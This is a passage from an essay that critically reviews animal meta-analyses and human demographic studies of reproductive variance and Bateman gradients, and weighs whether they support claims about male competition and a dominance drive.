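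Janicke and colleagues found no clear sex difference in how much mating success varies. The true average male coefficient of variation could be anywhere from slightly smaller than the female one to 1.6 times as large. Even the small estimated male excess may be too high, because less precise studies of I_s tended to report larger ones, which can happen when small studies with unexciting results go unpublished. They found no such pattern for I or the gradient.

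In 2024, Janicke estimated the average correlation between number of mates and number of offspring in the 48 species for which he also had data on gamete size. It was 0.66 in males and 0.38 in females, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.001). Number of mates therefore seems to account for about 43 per cent of the variation in reproductive success among males and 14 per cent among females (the squares of the correlations). The 48 species come from the 2016 data, so this analysis clarifies the earlier evidence but does not add an independent sample.

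### How much species differ

The average of 1.5 is a poor guide to any one species because the results vary so much. If all the studies had been measuring the same underlying sex difference in I, a standard statistic for the spread of their results would have been about 80, but it was 731. Sampling error accounts for only about a tenth of the variation among the estimates, and the same is true for I_s and, roughly, for the gradient. In bony fishes, the average sex difference in both I and the gradient was close to zero.

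The sex difference in sexual selection depends partly on who looks after the young. Janicke and colleagues sorted their estimates into species with no care, care by males only, care by both parents and care by females only. Selection was stronger on males than on females where females did the caring. Type of care accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in the sex difference for the gradient, 20 per cent for I and 15 per cent for I_s. The researchers also scored whether males or females had the more elaborate courtship, colours or weapons, which accounted for 14 to 22 per cent. Sexual selection on males tended to be stronger in species where males were the showier sex.

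Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues (2021), in *Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection*, found the same link with parental care. They reused most of the 2016 data, excluded hermaphrodites and added the superb starling, for a total of 64 species. They rated care on a five-point scale from female-only to male-only. Among the 32 species with some care and an estimate of I, the care rating accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the sex difference in I. The link between care and the Bateman gradient was not significant in the original data (P = 0.19), but became significant when they filled in missing values with statistical estimates.

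Unlike Janicke and colleagues, they found no link with differences in appearance, but the two results don't conflict. They measured body size, which Janicke and colleagues had left out because females of many species grow large to carry more eggs.

Neither study can show whether caring less makes a sex compete more, as Trivers argued, or whether competing for mates reduces care, as later theorists proposed, because either effect would produce the same correlation across species.

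Another possible source of variation is the operational sex ratio, the ratio of males to females that are ready to mate. Janicke and Morrow (2018) tested this in a further meta-analysis, *Operational sex ratio predicts the opportunity and direction of sexual selection*, and found that the ratio does predict both. Biologists had long assumed this relationship, but theorists had challenged it because a surplus of males does not mean that a few of them can monopolise the females.

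Their finding about the opportunity for sexual selection (I_s) needs careful interpretation, because I_s rises as mates become scarcer even when males get them at random. A correlation between I_s and the sex ratio across species is therefore partly a mathematical effect of mate scarcity. In the recent fruit-fly experiment at three sex ratios, I_s also rose with the proportion of males, although the males' numbers of mates varied no more than expected from random mating.

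### Whether the difference is more than luck

Premise 2 requires that males vary more in offspring number because of differences between the males themselves. The variance alone can't show this, since some of it is due to luck. Geneticists can remove much of the luck by measuring how similar relatives are in offspring number. If a male's brothers and half-brothers also tend to have many offspring, even in different places and with different rivals, inherited differences are probably part of the reason.

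Winkler, Moiron and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger net selection on males across animals*, gathered estimates of how much males and females vary in reproductive success and lifespan from 55 studies of 26 species. The studies used pedigrees, inbred lines, families of full or half siblings and, in two cases, twins. The data included 101 pairs of male and female estimates, 62 for reproductive success and 39 for lifespan. For each, the researchers compared the observed coefficient of variation with the genetic one, which includes only variation caused by inherited differences.

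| Male minus female coefficient of variation | All species | Polygamous species | Socially monogamous species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive success, observed | 0.234 | 0.312 | −0.012 |
| Reproductive success, genetic | 0.086 | 0.119 | −0.015 |
| Lifespan, observed | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.026 |
| Lifespan, genetic | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.050 |

Inherited differences affected reproductive success more in males than in females, with a 95 per cent interval for the sex difference across all species of 0.043 to 0.128. The sex difference was indistinguishable from zero for lifespan, and for reproductive success in monogamous species. This pattern is what one would expect if competition for mates and fertilisations were responsible.

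It is the best cross-species evidence for premise 2 because it avoids two weaknesses of the 2016 figures. Chance differences in mating success are not inherited, so they do not add to the genetic variance. Errors in assigning fathers can inflate the observed variance among males, but they should not inflate the genetic variance.

Winkler and colleagues note several limits to the evidence. Only six of the 26 species were monogamous, and monogamy evolved only three times among them, so the comparison between mating systems rests on few independent cases. Sex explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the genetic figures. Genetic variance in reproductive success also reflects health, sperm quality and everything else that affects offspring number, so it doesn't isolate the ability to win mates.

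Winkler and colleagues also found that the observed variation in reproductive success hardly predicted the genetic variation. It accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in genetic variation across studies of males and 1 per cent across studies of females, or 7 and 13 per cent once they allowed for relatedness between species. So even in a species where a few males father most of the young, there may be little inherited difference between them and the males that father none. This limits what anyone can conclude from a high I, including in humans.

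Singh and Punzalan (2018), in *The strength of sex-specific selection in the wild*, pooled 865 estimates of selection on traits in wild populations. They found that selection was generally stronger in males, mainly through the parts of reproductive success related to gaining mates. This supports premise 2 more directly than any variance does, because each estimate links success to a trait of the animal. However, both this synthesis and the 2016 one revealed "tremendous variability across taxa", according to *Female‐specific resource limitation does not make the opportunity for selection more female biased*.

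Strong selection on males does not always favor the same traits. Roughgarden describes a five-year study of lark buntings, songbirds of the American prairies, in which the traits associated with male success changed from year to year. For some traits, the direction of selection reversed. In 2008, researchers reported similar fluctuations in Soay sheep on a Scottish island and in red junglefowl. In such populations, a male trait can be under strong selection every season and still change little over a century.

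### Females that gain from extra mates

Bateman's second graph showed females gaining nothing after their first mate. Fromonteil and colleagues tested whether that holds across animals. They took the female gradients from the 2016 data and added studies published up to March 2022 and some unpublished beetle data, for a total of 120 estimates from 84 studies of 77 species. Many of the original slopes were not in comparable units, so they converted all of them to correlations between number of mates and number of offspring.

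| Estimates included | Average correlation in females | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| Mates inferred from parentage | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Matings observed | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Including females that never mated | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| Excluding females that never mated | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Species where most females have several mates | 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
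| Species where most females have one mate | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |

On average, females with more mates had more offspring, and not only because a female must mate at least once to breed. The average relationship was positive however the researchers measured it, except that the result was uncertain in species where most females have a single mate.

Number of mates accounts for about 25 per cent of the variation in female reproductive success when mates are inferred from parentage, but only about 5 per cent when matings are observed. Some of the apparent benefit to females of having more mates is therefore a product of the method. This error would produce steeper gradients in species with small broods. Fromonteil and colleagues checked for that pattern and did not find it, but the gap between the two methods is still the stronger reason for caution.

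They also argued that females evolved to mate with several males because they benefit from it. They said the link between the gradient and the number of females with several mates refutes two rival explanations. One is that females give in because resisting persistent males harms them more than mating does. The other is that genes for eager mating spread because of their effect on males and affect females as a by-product.

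"Refutes" is too strong, because a correlation depends on how much the number of mates varies as well as on how many offspring each mate adds. In a species where almost every female has one mate, the correlation will tend to be low even if a second mate would increase a female's offspring. The researchers checked that their correlations closely tracked the relative slopes where both were available, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Extra mates also may not cause the extra offspring, as they apparently didn't in the junglefowl hens.

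A positive female gradient is compatible with Bateman's third principle, which requires only that the male gradient be steeper. It contradicts the common stronger version, in which a female gains nothing from mating more than once. It also doesn't show that females compete for mates as males do. If males gain even more from extra mates, willing males will be plentiful, and a female who wants a second mate may not have to fight for one.

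### A fish in which females compete

If the measures produced a male excess whatever the animals did, they could not test Bateman's principles. The Gulf pipefish is a good check because its females compete for males. The female transfers her eggs to a sealed pouch on the male's belly, where he fertilises and carries them. Females are larger than males, with iridescent bands and a deep, keeled abdomen, and males prefer large mates.

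Rose, Paczolt and Jones (2013), in *The effects of synthetic estrogen exposure on premating and postmating episodes*, tested whether a contraceptive hormone that reaches coastal water changes selection. They put eight males and eight females in each of 14 tanks for two weeks and added a low dose of the hormone to half the tanks. In the seven untreated tanks, 51 of the 56 males became pregnant, each by one female. Only 29 of the 55 females mated, and 14 of those had more than one mate.

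From these numbers, I_s in the untreated tanks was about 0.1 for males and more than 1 for females, so mating success varied more among females. Across both treatments, females with one mate transferred 32 eggs on average and females with several transferred 69, because they had filled more pouches. These measures can therefore detect Bateman's pattern when the sex roles are reversed.

The pipefish also illustrate a limit of the measures, because most of the contrast in I_s would have arisen without any competition among the females, just as a male excess can arise without competition among males. Each male held one brood, and the researchers killed him on its eighth day to count the eggs, so no male had time for a second mate. If every pregnant male had taken a random female from his tank, about 21 of the 55 females would have had no mate. The observed figure was 26, which may be slightly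 too high because the researchers could not identify the mothers of two broods.

*The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients* (Lehtonen, Parker and Whittington, 2024) models the reversal with the same rules for both sexes and a limit on how many eggs or embryos an animal can carry. A male whose pouch is full gains little from another mate, while a female with eggs to spare gains another pouch to put them in. Unlike Lehtonen's earlier models, this one includes care by fathers, but it takes the male's pouch as given and so doesn't explain why males took on the brooding, which was Roughgarden's question.

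### Which animals researchers study

The animal behaviour biologist Zuleyma Tang-Martínez has persistently criticised Bateman's principles. Janicke and colleagues cite her survey of the field, which includes species where sexual selection is similar in both sexes and species with reversed sex roles. They also quote her 2012 comment on the repetition of Bateman's experiment, in which she concluded: "At best, Bateman's principles should be considered as hypotheses and approached with great care."

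Her counterexamples refute Bateman's expectation that the pattern would hold in nearly every species with separate sexes. They aren't evidence against the average difference, which already includes such species. Janicke and colleagues argue that their data probably contain too many of them, because researchers are drawn to reversed species as tests of the theory. Sixteen of their 96 sets of measurements come from species in which only males provide care. If Janicke and colleagues are right, the true average difference is larger than the one they found.

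Other imbalances are harder to judge. Arthropods, which make up the great majority of animal species, supplied 20 of the 77 species in Fromonteil and colleagues' data, against 15 fishes and 13 birds. Allowing for relatedness helps correct for over-represented groups, but it can't supply information about groups nobody has studied. Fromonteil and colleagues also found that studies of competition among males and choice by females vastly outnumber studies of competition among females and choice by males. Janicke and colleagues reduced the effect of this imbalance by including only studies that reported figures for both sexes.

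Researchers' expectations might also shape what they look for. For *Let's talk about sex*, Pollo and Kasumovic surveyed people about how often male and female animals compete, choose mates, mate with several partners and care for young. They recruited respondents on Twitter and through 15,337 email addresses taken from papers on sexual selection and mating systems, and analysed 1,057 responses. People from countries with more gender inequality agreed more with the traditional picture of competitive males and choosy, caring females. People who had studied choice by males, care by fathers or competition among females agreed with it less.

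The survey shows that beliefs differ, but not that they distort measurements. The differences may arise because people who have spent years studying caring fathers know more about them, or because people choose topics that suit views they already hold. A belief about animals is also unlikely to change the number of offspring that a genetic test assigns to a male, though it could more easily affect which species researchers pick, which results they write up and how they interpret them. The meta-analyses checked for missing studies, which could reveal selective reporting, and found a problem only for I_s.

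### What the measurements can't separate

Of the 96 sets of measurements behind the 2016 estimates, 64 inferred mates from parentage, the method whose weakness Collet and colleagues exposed in junglefowl. Another 13 counted the partners an animal mated with, and 19 counted copulations. Janicke and colleagues replied that inferring mates from parentage inflates the gradient in both sexes, so it need not bias the difference between them. They added that studies of a related problem, incomplete paternity data, had found effects on the size of the sex difference but not on its direction.

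The junglefowl data partly support the reply, because correcting the count of mates shrank the sex difference in slope but didn't reverse it. The direction of the average gradient is therefore more trustworthy than its size. For I_s, counting mates from parentage alone may even have hidden a sex difference. The male coefficient of variation in the junglefowl was about twice the female one with parentage alone and more than three times with observed matings, although the second ratio is unreliable because the female value was almost zero.

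The other weakness is that, as Sanghvi and colleagues note, few studies control how many mates an animal gets. In their simulations, the male gradient was most misleading when males with many mates also got the more fertile females, or induced females to give them more eggs. Links between number of mates and the quality or amount of a male's sperm distorted it less. This difference was greatest when females made few eggs, males made millions of sperm and sperm from different males did not compete, because a male then has more than enough sperm and his success depends on the number of eggs available.

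They suggest recording the order in which a male mates, because comparing the number of offspring from his first, second and later mates can show which factor is at work. They also recommend controlling statistically for a confounding trait, but only if extra mates don't raise a male's success through that trait. Few of the studies behind the current averages did either.

### Whether "confirmed" is the right word

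The evidence differs for each of Bateman's three principles, although the 2016 paper is titled "Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom".

On average across species, reproductive success varies more among males than among females. The 2016 interval comes close to zero, but the results on inherited differences and on selection in the wild also support this conclusion. The critics largely accept it. Mokos and colleagues opened their 2024 reply with a passage from another review that describes competition within the sexes as usually much stronger among males, while insisting that sex roles vary. Premise 1 is therefore sound for animals in general, but it fails in some species and gives little indication of how large the difference is in any particular one.

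The evidence does not confirm that males vary more than females in mating success. The average difference was small, compatible with zero and possibly inflated by missing studies. Janicke and colleagues advised caution because I_s is a disputed measure of sexual selection. But Bateman's second principle is a claim about variance in number of mates, which is what I_s measures, and Krakauer et al., who defended I_s against its critics, recommended variance measures for this kind of question. The data don't refute the principle either, since they are also compatible with a substantial male excess, and counting mates by parentage may have obscured the difference.

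The third principle, that reproductive success depends more on number of mates in males than in females, has better support. Janicke's separate estimates for each sex show this difference clearly, and Lehtonen's models offer a reason for it. The studies have confirmed that the correlation between number of mates and reproductive success is steeper in males. How much of the correlation arises because extra mates lead to more offspring remains uncertain, especially for females.

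"Darwinian sex roles" also covers more than these three quantities. Darwin described eager males and choosy females, but the 2016 synthesis included no measurements of eagerness or choosiness. A 2015 meta-analysis by Liam Dougherty and David Shuker found no support for a sex difference in the strength of mate choice. Kokko and Jennions objected that researchers tend to test for choice only in a sex that already seems to be choosing, which would make the sexes look more alike than they are. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the sexes differ in how strongly they choose.

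A larger male variance or a steeper male gradient doesn't rule out random mating, as the lottery and Sutherland's argument about unequal waits showed. The figures from Janicke and colleagues therefore don't settle whether chance and environment alone explain sex roles, although the team concluded that its results "clearly" reject that idea. Stronger evidence against chance came later, from the inherited differences that Winkler and colleagues measured in polygamous species.

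## Reproductive variance and Bateman gradients in humans

Species differ so much that an average across animals reveals little about how unequally men and women reproduce. Measuring that requires counts of children for both sexes in the same population, including people who had none, and few datasets have them. Brown and colleagues collected 18 such datasets, most of which count the children of men and women past reproductive age.

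| Population | Marriage system | Men: mean (variance) | Women: mean (variance) | Variance ratio, men ÷ women | I, men | I, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 3.4 (6.0) | 3.5 (7.6) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Norway, 1700–1900 | Monogamy | 4.7 (8.5) | 4.5 (8.3) | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Pitcairn Island | Monogamy | 4.6 (23.6) | 4.7 (23.2) | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Yomut Turkmen, Iran | Polygyny | 5.1 (8.1) | 3.9 (7.1) | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
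| Sweden, 1825–1896 | Monogamy | 2.1 (11.5) | 2.4 (9.7) | 1.18 | 2.61 | 1.68 |
| Dominica | Monogamy | 4.4 (14.3) | 5.0 (11.6) | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Pimbwe, Tanzania | Serial monogamy | 6.0 (9.0) | 6.1 (7.3) | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| United States | Monogamy | 2.0 (2.3) | 2.0 (1.8) | 1.27 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Aka, Central African Republic | Polygyny | 6.3 (8.6) | 6.2 (5.2) | 1.66 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dobe !Kung, Botswana | Serial monogamy | 5.1 (8.6) | 4.7 (4.9) | 1.77 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
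| Hadza, Tanzania | Polygyny | 4.3 (9.8) | 3.6 (5.1) | 1.93 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Yanomamo, Venezuela | Polygyny | 3.7 (10.1) | 3.4 (4.4) | 2.30 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Dazagada, Chad | Polygyny | 8.6 (15.0) | 6.4 (6.5) | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Arabs, Chad | Polygyny | 10.3 (14.4) | 8.3 (5.1) | 2.82 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Xavante, Brazil | Polygyny | 3.6 (12.1) | 3.6 (3.9) | 3.10 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Kipsigis, Kenya | Polygyny | 10.9 (24.4) | 6.6 (5.9) | 4.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
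| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 6.4 (15.1) | 7.8 (3.6) | 4.22 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 6.1 (10.7) | 3.2 (2.3) | 4.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Men's reproductive success varied more than women's in 17 of the 18 populations, but in ten of them the male variance was less than twice the female variance. Some samples are very small. The Aka sample has 29 men and 34 women, and its ratio of 1.66 is not statistically distinguishable from equal variance.

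Brown and colleagues found that the ratio was higher in polygynous societies, where some men have several wives at once, than in monogamous ones. In the six monogamous populations it averaged about 1.1 and did not differ significantly from one. But the ratio was also among the highest in the Ache, who practised serial monogamy, in which people have one spouse at a time but may have several over a lifetime.

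### What the averages do to the ratios

Dogon men averaged 6.1 children and Dogon women 3.2. Fathers and mothers must have the same total number of children, so this gap means that the men and women in the sample were not each other's only possible partners. Researchers may have missed men who never married, or men may marry much younger women in a growing population. If a population grows by 3 per cent a year and husbands are ten years older than their wives, each year's group of men has about a third more women to marry than if spouses were the same age.

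Variance tends to rise with the mean, so the comparison should use I, the variance divided by the square of the mean. Brown and colleagues also published ratios of I, but for most populations these match division by the mean, not its square. The last two columns of the table are therefore calculated from the published means and variances. Using I, the Dogon ratio falls from 4.75 to 1.3 and the Kipsigis ratio from 4.18 to 1.5. The median for all 18 populations falls from 1.7 to 1.4, and men's I exceeds women's in 15. Polygynous populations still have a higher median ratio than monogamous ones, 1.5 compared with 1.2, but with so few populations chance could easily produce that gap. Where researchers missed unmarried men, the corrected ratio is too low, because leaving out childless men lowers men's I.

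The I columns also show how unequal reproduction was within each sex, which the ratios do not. The median I for men is 0.29 in the polygynous populations and 0.66 in the monogamous ones, and for women it is 0.22 and 0.54. Men's numbers of children in the polygynous societies were not especially unequal relative to their average, and women's were even less so. Part of the reason is that families were larger, and luck makes less difference to relative numbers when everyone has more children.

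### Utah as polygyny declined

Societies such as the Dogon and the Swedes differ in much besides polygyny, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. In *Mating system change reduces the strength of sexual selection*, Moorad, Promislow and colleagues (2011) instead followed one population through a change in its marriage system. They studied people born in Utah between 1830 and 1894, when many Mormon settlers practised polygyny. Live Science's *Polygamy Good for Men, Bad for Women* reported their estimate that almost 18 per cent of married men born in 1833 had several wives, against less than 1 per cent a few decades later. Congress had outlawed polygamy in US territories in 1862, and the Mormon church renounced it in 1890.

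Moorad and colleagues concluded that sexual selection weakened as polygyny declined. According to the summary in *A matter of time* (Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues, 2023), having several mates increased the number of children for men in Utah but not for women. Michael Wade, one of Moorad's co-authors, told Live Science that nothing else about the population changed. That is hard to accept because the births spanned six decades on a frontier whose population was growing, so the decline in polygyny may not fully explain why sexual selection weakened.

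Polygyny in Utah did not have the effect it has in the second imaginary village, where it leaves six men in ten without a wife. *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (2025) used 26 million records from the 1880 US census to compare 24 counties where Mormons practised polygyny with the rest of the country. The proportion of men in their twenties who had never married was lower in the polygynous counties than in the rest of the West, the Midwest or the Northeast. Unmarried men may have left the polygynous counties, which a county comparison would not reveal. Still, the result is a reason not to infer men's reproductive variance from the marriage rules alone.

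### Finland before industry

*Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population* (Courtiol, Pettay and colleagues, 2012) had better data than most studies. It used Finnish church books, kept for tax purposes, to follow 5,923 people born between 1760 and 1849 in four farming and fishing populations, including those who died young, never married or moved away. The church allowed only monogamy and forbade divorce, so people could remarry only after a spouse died.

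Men's I was 24 per cent higher than women's, whereas women varied more in the Finnish sample in the table above, which comes from a similar place and period. That sample had only 125 men and 138 women, and Courtiol and colleagues criticise earlier studies for leaving out the variation that childless people introduce.

In their records, 46 per cent of boys died before the age of 15, compared with 43 per cent of girls, so part of men's greater variance in number of children came from early death rather than mating. Among the survivors, 82 per cent of men and 88 per cent of women married, and 19 per cent of the married men and 14 per cent of the married women married again. I_s was 62 per cent higher in men, and differences in mating success explained most of men's greater variance.

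The standardised Bateman gradient was 24 per cent steeper for men than for women. It mostly reflects the difference between having a spouse and having none, because it includes people who never married. Among people who had married at least once, the slope was 0.34 for men and 0.07 for women, and the figure for women was compatible with zero. Courtiol and colleagues attribute this difference between the sexes to age. Of the women who remarried, 42 per cent were past 41, the median age at which women stopped having children, while only 20 per cent of the men who remarried married a woman that old.

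Jones's index, the most that competition for spouses could have shifted the average of a trait in a generation, was 0.37 standard deviations for both sexes together and 58 per cent higher for men than for women. The figure for both sexes was a quarter of the limit for all forms of selection combined. Courtiol and colleagues did not measure any trait that helped people to marry.

### Serial marriage in the United States and Finland

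*Serial monogamy increases reproductive success in men but not in women* (Jokela, Rotkirch and colleagues, 2010) tested the gradient in the contemporary United States, where either spouse can end a marriage, using data on 3,700 men and 4,010 women. Men's variance exceeded women's by only 5 per cent for number of spouses and 10 per cent for number of children. Men who had married three or more times had 19 per cent more children than men who had married once, while women who had married more than once did not have more children. The sex differences were larger among Black and Hispanic participants than among White ones.

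Counting marriages misses couples who live together without marrying. It can also reverse cause and effect, because couples may marry when they are expecting or planning a child. Andersson and colleagues avoided both problems by using Finnish population registers, which record who lives with whom. They counted a union when a man and a woman shared an address for more than 90 days, were not close relatives, and were less than 20 years apart in age. The study followed 219,086 people born between 1969 and 1972 up to the age of 46.

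On average, men varied more than women in number of children and number of unions. The standardised slope of children on unions was 0.157 for men and 0.061 for women, which fits Bateman's third principle. But when the researchers left out the 8 per cent of people who had never had a union, the slope became negative for both sexes, because people with several partners had fewer children than people who had stayed with one.

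Men in the lowest quarter of incomes were the exception. Those with five or more unions had almost half a child more than those with one, but the number of unions made almost no difference among women with similarly low incomes. In the highest quarter, men and women with five or more unions had about half a child fewer than those with one.

Total time spent in unions predicted a person's number of children better than the number of partners did. People who had spent more years in unions had more children, and the increase was larger for men. Once Andersson and colleagues took those years into account, the effect of the number of unions disappeared. New partners therefore seem to matter mainly because they add time in which children can be born.

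Finns of this generation averaged about 1.8 children. In a population that uses contraception, the number of children people have partly reflects how many they want, so these slopes may differ greatly from those in a population without it. But the slopes show that a gradient can be positive for men without any benefit from a second mate.

### Years of marriage in Mpimbwe

The Pimbwe of western Tanzania, who grow cassava and maize, do not limit their families in this way. Either partner can leave a marriage, and many people marry several times. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross (2019), in *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population*, used 20 years of censuses from one village, with records of 1,713 people. They measured reproductive success as the number of children who survived to age five.

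Among people aged 45 and over, the opportunity for selection (I) was 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. The difference disappeared among those over 55, although that sample was smaller. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross measured marital success in several ways and calculated each gradient as an elasticity, the percentage change in number of children associated with a 1 per cent change in marital success.

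| Measure of marital success | I_s, men | I_s, women | Elasticity, men | Elasticity, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of spouses | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Years married | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Effective years married | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

When mating success is measured by number of spouses, there is no sex difference and almost no gradient. The usual pattern appears when it is measured by years of marriage, and is clearer when each year is weighted by the ages of both partners to give "effective" years. Men with 10 per cent more effective years had about 9 per cent more surviving children, compared with about 5 per cent more for women.

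When the model included both measures, having twice as many spouses but the same number of effective years went with about 8 per cent fewer children for a man (an elasticity of −0.12) and 7 per cent more for a woman (0.10).

Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross suggest that women leave poor providers for better ones, in a place where harvests are unreliable and theft within households often causes divorce. They also note that especially fertile women may attract more husbands, as seems to have happened with the junglefowl hens. Their data can't separate these explanations.

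They conclude that the Pimbwe fit all three of Bateman's principles when mating success means time spent married. This substantially redefines the principles, which concern the number of mates. The model also weights years of marriage by age, and it estimates those weights from the same births it then uses the weighted years to predict, which helps the weighted measure fit. Unweighted years give a similar sex difference, so the weights don't create it. But much of that difference arises because men can go on having children later in life, often with younger second wives.

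*Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* (2018) found, in data on individuals from 29 populations, that each additional wife tended to add less to a man's reproductive success than the one before. Children need food, land and a father's time, and a man with three wives must divide these among three families.

### Men and women against other mammals

Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, used a much larger sample, with records of 80,223 people in 90 societies and data on 49 species of wild mammal. They measured inequality with the multinomial index, M, which compares the observed inequality with what would arise if every individual had the same chance of producing each child. M is zero when the two match, positive when reproduction is more unequal than this and negative when it is more equal. It also adjusts for age, since older people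 have had longer to have children.

In each of the two imaginary villages, ten men father 30 children in total. If each child were equally likely to belong to any of the men, the variance in children per man would average 2.7. The actual variance is zero in the village where everyone marries once, so M is negative, and 18 in the village with polygyny, so M is positive.

M improves on I, but its baseline does not account for all the chance variation in men's number of children, because a man usually has several children with each wife. If each of the ten women had picked a husband at random and then had three children, the men's variance would average 8.1, three times the baseline, and M would be positive even though the men were all equally attractive.

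Ross and colleagues found that reproductive success was, on average, less unequal among men than among the males of other mammals, and about as unequal among women as among other female mammals. The sex difference was therefore smaller in humans, although still within the mammalian range. Reproductive success was reliably more unequal among men than among women in every type of marriage system examined, even where society imposed monogamy.

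The contrast was greatest among polygynous populations. On the square-root scale that Ross and colleagues used for M, men in 14 polygynous societies scored 0.59 lower than males in 41 polygynous mammal species, and the sex difference was 0.80 smaller in humans. Women scored 0.20 higher than females of those species, although the interval just included zero.

Ross and colleagues expected men to be less unequal in reproductive success where institutions impose monogamy, but found no clear difference. The sex difference in inequality was larger where polygyny was common, mostly because women there were more equal, which matches the pattern in Brown and colleagues' table. However, in 19 populations with more precise figures on polygyny, men were more unequal where a larger share of women had co-wives.

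The broad categories may hide this trend because "polygynous" covers very different situations. Over 80 per cent of human societies permit polygyny, but in only about a third do more than 20 per cent of men have several wives at once. Where polygyny is more common, it is often a stage of life. If most men marry a second wife in middle age, then at any one time some men have two wives and many have none, but over their lifetimes the men may have similar numbers of children.

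Ross and colleagues found partial support for two explanations of why reproduction is relatively equal among men. One is that children depend heavily on both parents, so a man gains little by spreading his resources over many families. The other is that social rules limit polygyny even where some men are rich enough to support many wives. Provisioning can't be the whole explanation, because reproduction is very unequal within both sexes in other monogamous mammals, where provisioning matters a great deal.

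### What the records leave out

All these studies depend on knowing who fathered each child, and most rely on self-reports or written records. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, another study of Finnish parishes, cites a worldwide median of 9 per cent of children fathered by a man other than the recorded father, and estimates 1.7 to 3.3 per cent for its own parishes.

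The effect on men's variance depends on who those fathers are. Suppose that in the polygynous village three bachelors had each fathered one of the 30 children, one in each of the three households with the most wives. The variance would fall from 18 to 13.2. If the man with four wives had instead fathered one child in each of the other three husbands' households, it would rise to 22.8. Courtiol and colleagues expect the second kind of error in monogamous populations if married men father most of these children, which would make their estimates too low. Among the Himba of southern Africa, by contrast, many married women openly have other partners, which may make men's numbers of children more equal than their marriages suggest.

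Remarriage after a death creates a different problem. In historical Finland, a man could have a second wife only if he outlived the first, so his number of wives depended on how long they both lived. A man who lived long also had more time to have children. Some of the link between wives and children may therefore reflect health or luck, not success in competing for mates. This matters for the evidence as a whole because much of it comes from historical populations in which women could not start a divorce, as Andersson and colleagues point out.

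Counting children before people have finished having them can bias the comparison in either direction. Men can go on having children after women stop, so a study that counts everyone's children at 45 may miss some of the men's. This effect was tiny in modern Finland, where fewer than 1.5 per cent of men's children were born after the father was 46, but it may be much larger where older men marry young women. The Finnish parish study was about the timing of births, so it left out people who never had children, and its records can't be used to measure how much men and women varied in number of children.

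Having more children also doesn't always lead to more descendants. In *Effects of remarriage after widowhood on long-term fitness*, Pettay, Rotkirch and colleagues (2014) warn that in species where parents care for their young, additional mates may increase the number of offspring but reduce their quality. A gradient based on births would then overstate the benefit of additional mates.

### Why living populations don't settle the past

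Premise 3 concerns selection on men over many thousands of years. Researchers usually use data from hunter-gatherers as a substitute for evidence from that period. The Aka, !Kung, Hadza and Ache in the table lived largely by hunting and gathering, and their variance ratios range from 1.66 to 4.22. Nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles the populations in which human motives evolved.

Larger samples narrow the range only a little. In the 25 foraging societies studied by Ross and colleagues, polygyny was common in two, rare but permitted in 13 and absent by custom in 10. They also cite an average of 14 per cent of married forager men having more than one wife. But these are recent societies, many in contact with farmers, states and markets. Utah went from widespread polygyny to almost none in a few decades, so a marriage system recorded in the twentieth century is weak evidence of the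 system in the same place a thousand years earlier.

Body size and the Y chromosome offer indirect evidence. Men are larger than women on average, as males tend to be in species where they compete for several mates. The Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so its diversity falls if a few men father most of the sons in each generation. *SMARTPOP* (2014) found in computer simulations that this diversity fell soon after a small population adopted polygyny. Ross and colleagues say the body-size and Y-chromosome evidence suggests mild to moderate polygyny in the human past, but note that others dispute it.

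Neither kind of evidence gives a value for men's I or their Bateman gradient. Population growth also changes genetic diversity, and in the SMARTPOP simulations diversity took about 200 generations to reach a new balance after a population doubled. Low diversity on the Y chromosome today could therefore reflect polygyny, a small population in the past, or both.

### Premises 1 and 2 in humans

Premise 1 holds for humans on average, but the difference is small. Men were more unequal than women in reproductive success in most of the populations listed by Brown and colleagues and in every type of marriage system examined by Ross and colleagues. But the typical difference is closer to the ratio of 1.4 in I than to the Dogon's 4.75, and in some monogamous populations it is too small to detect. Premise 1 alone is therefore not enough to support an argument that depends on a few men having fathered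 most of each generation.

Premise 2, which requires that men with some heritable trait gained more mates, has weaker support. In historical Finland, most of men's excess variance came from marrying and remarrying, and men's gradients were steeper than women's in Utah, in the United States and, measured by years married, in Mpimbwe. But a steep gradient doesn't show that such a trait was responsible. A widower who remarries, or a man who happens to reach marrying age when women are plentiful, adds to the variance without passing on any trait that helped him.

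## Whether unequal reproduction selects for a drive to dominate

Men's somewhat greater reproductive variance doesn't reveal which men had the extra children. According to premise 3, they were the men who sought dominance, and so a dominance drive spread. For unequal reproduction to have that effect, four conditions must hold:

1. The inequality among men is more than luck.
2. Dominance is what gives the successful men their extra children.
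3. Men differ in dominance partly because of their genes.
4. Selection acts on the wish to dominate, and not only on the size or strength that helps a man do it.

The best evidence on the first condition is still the inherited differences that Winkler and colleagues measured in polygamous animals, but these could be differences in any trait that affects the number of offspring.

### Succeeding without dominating

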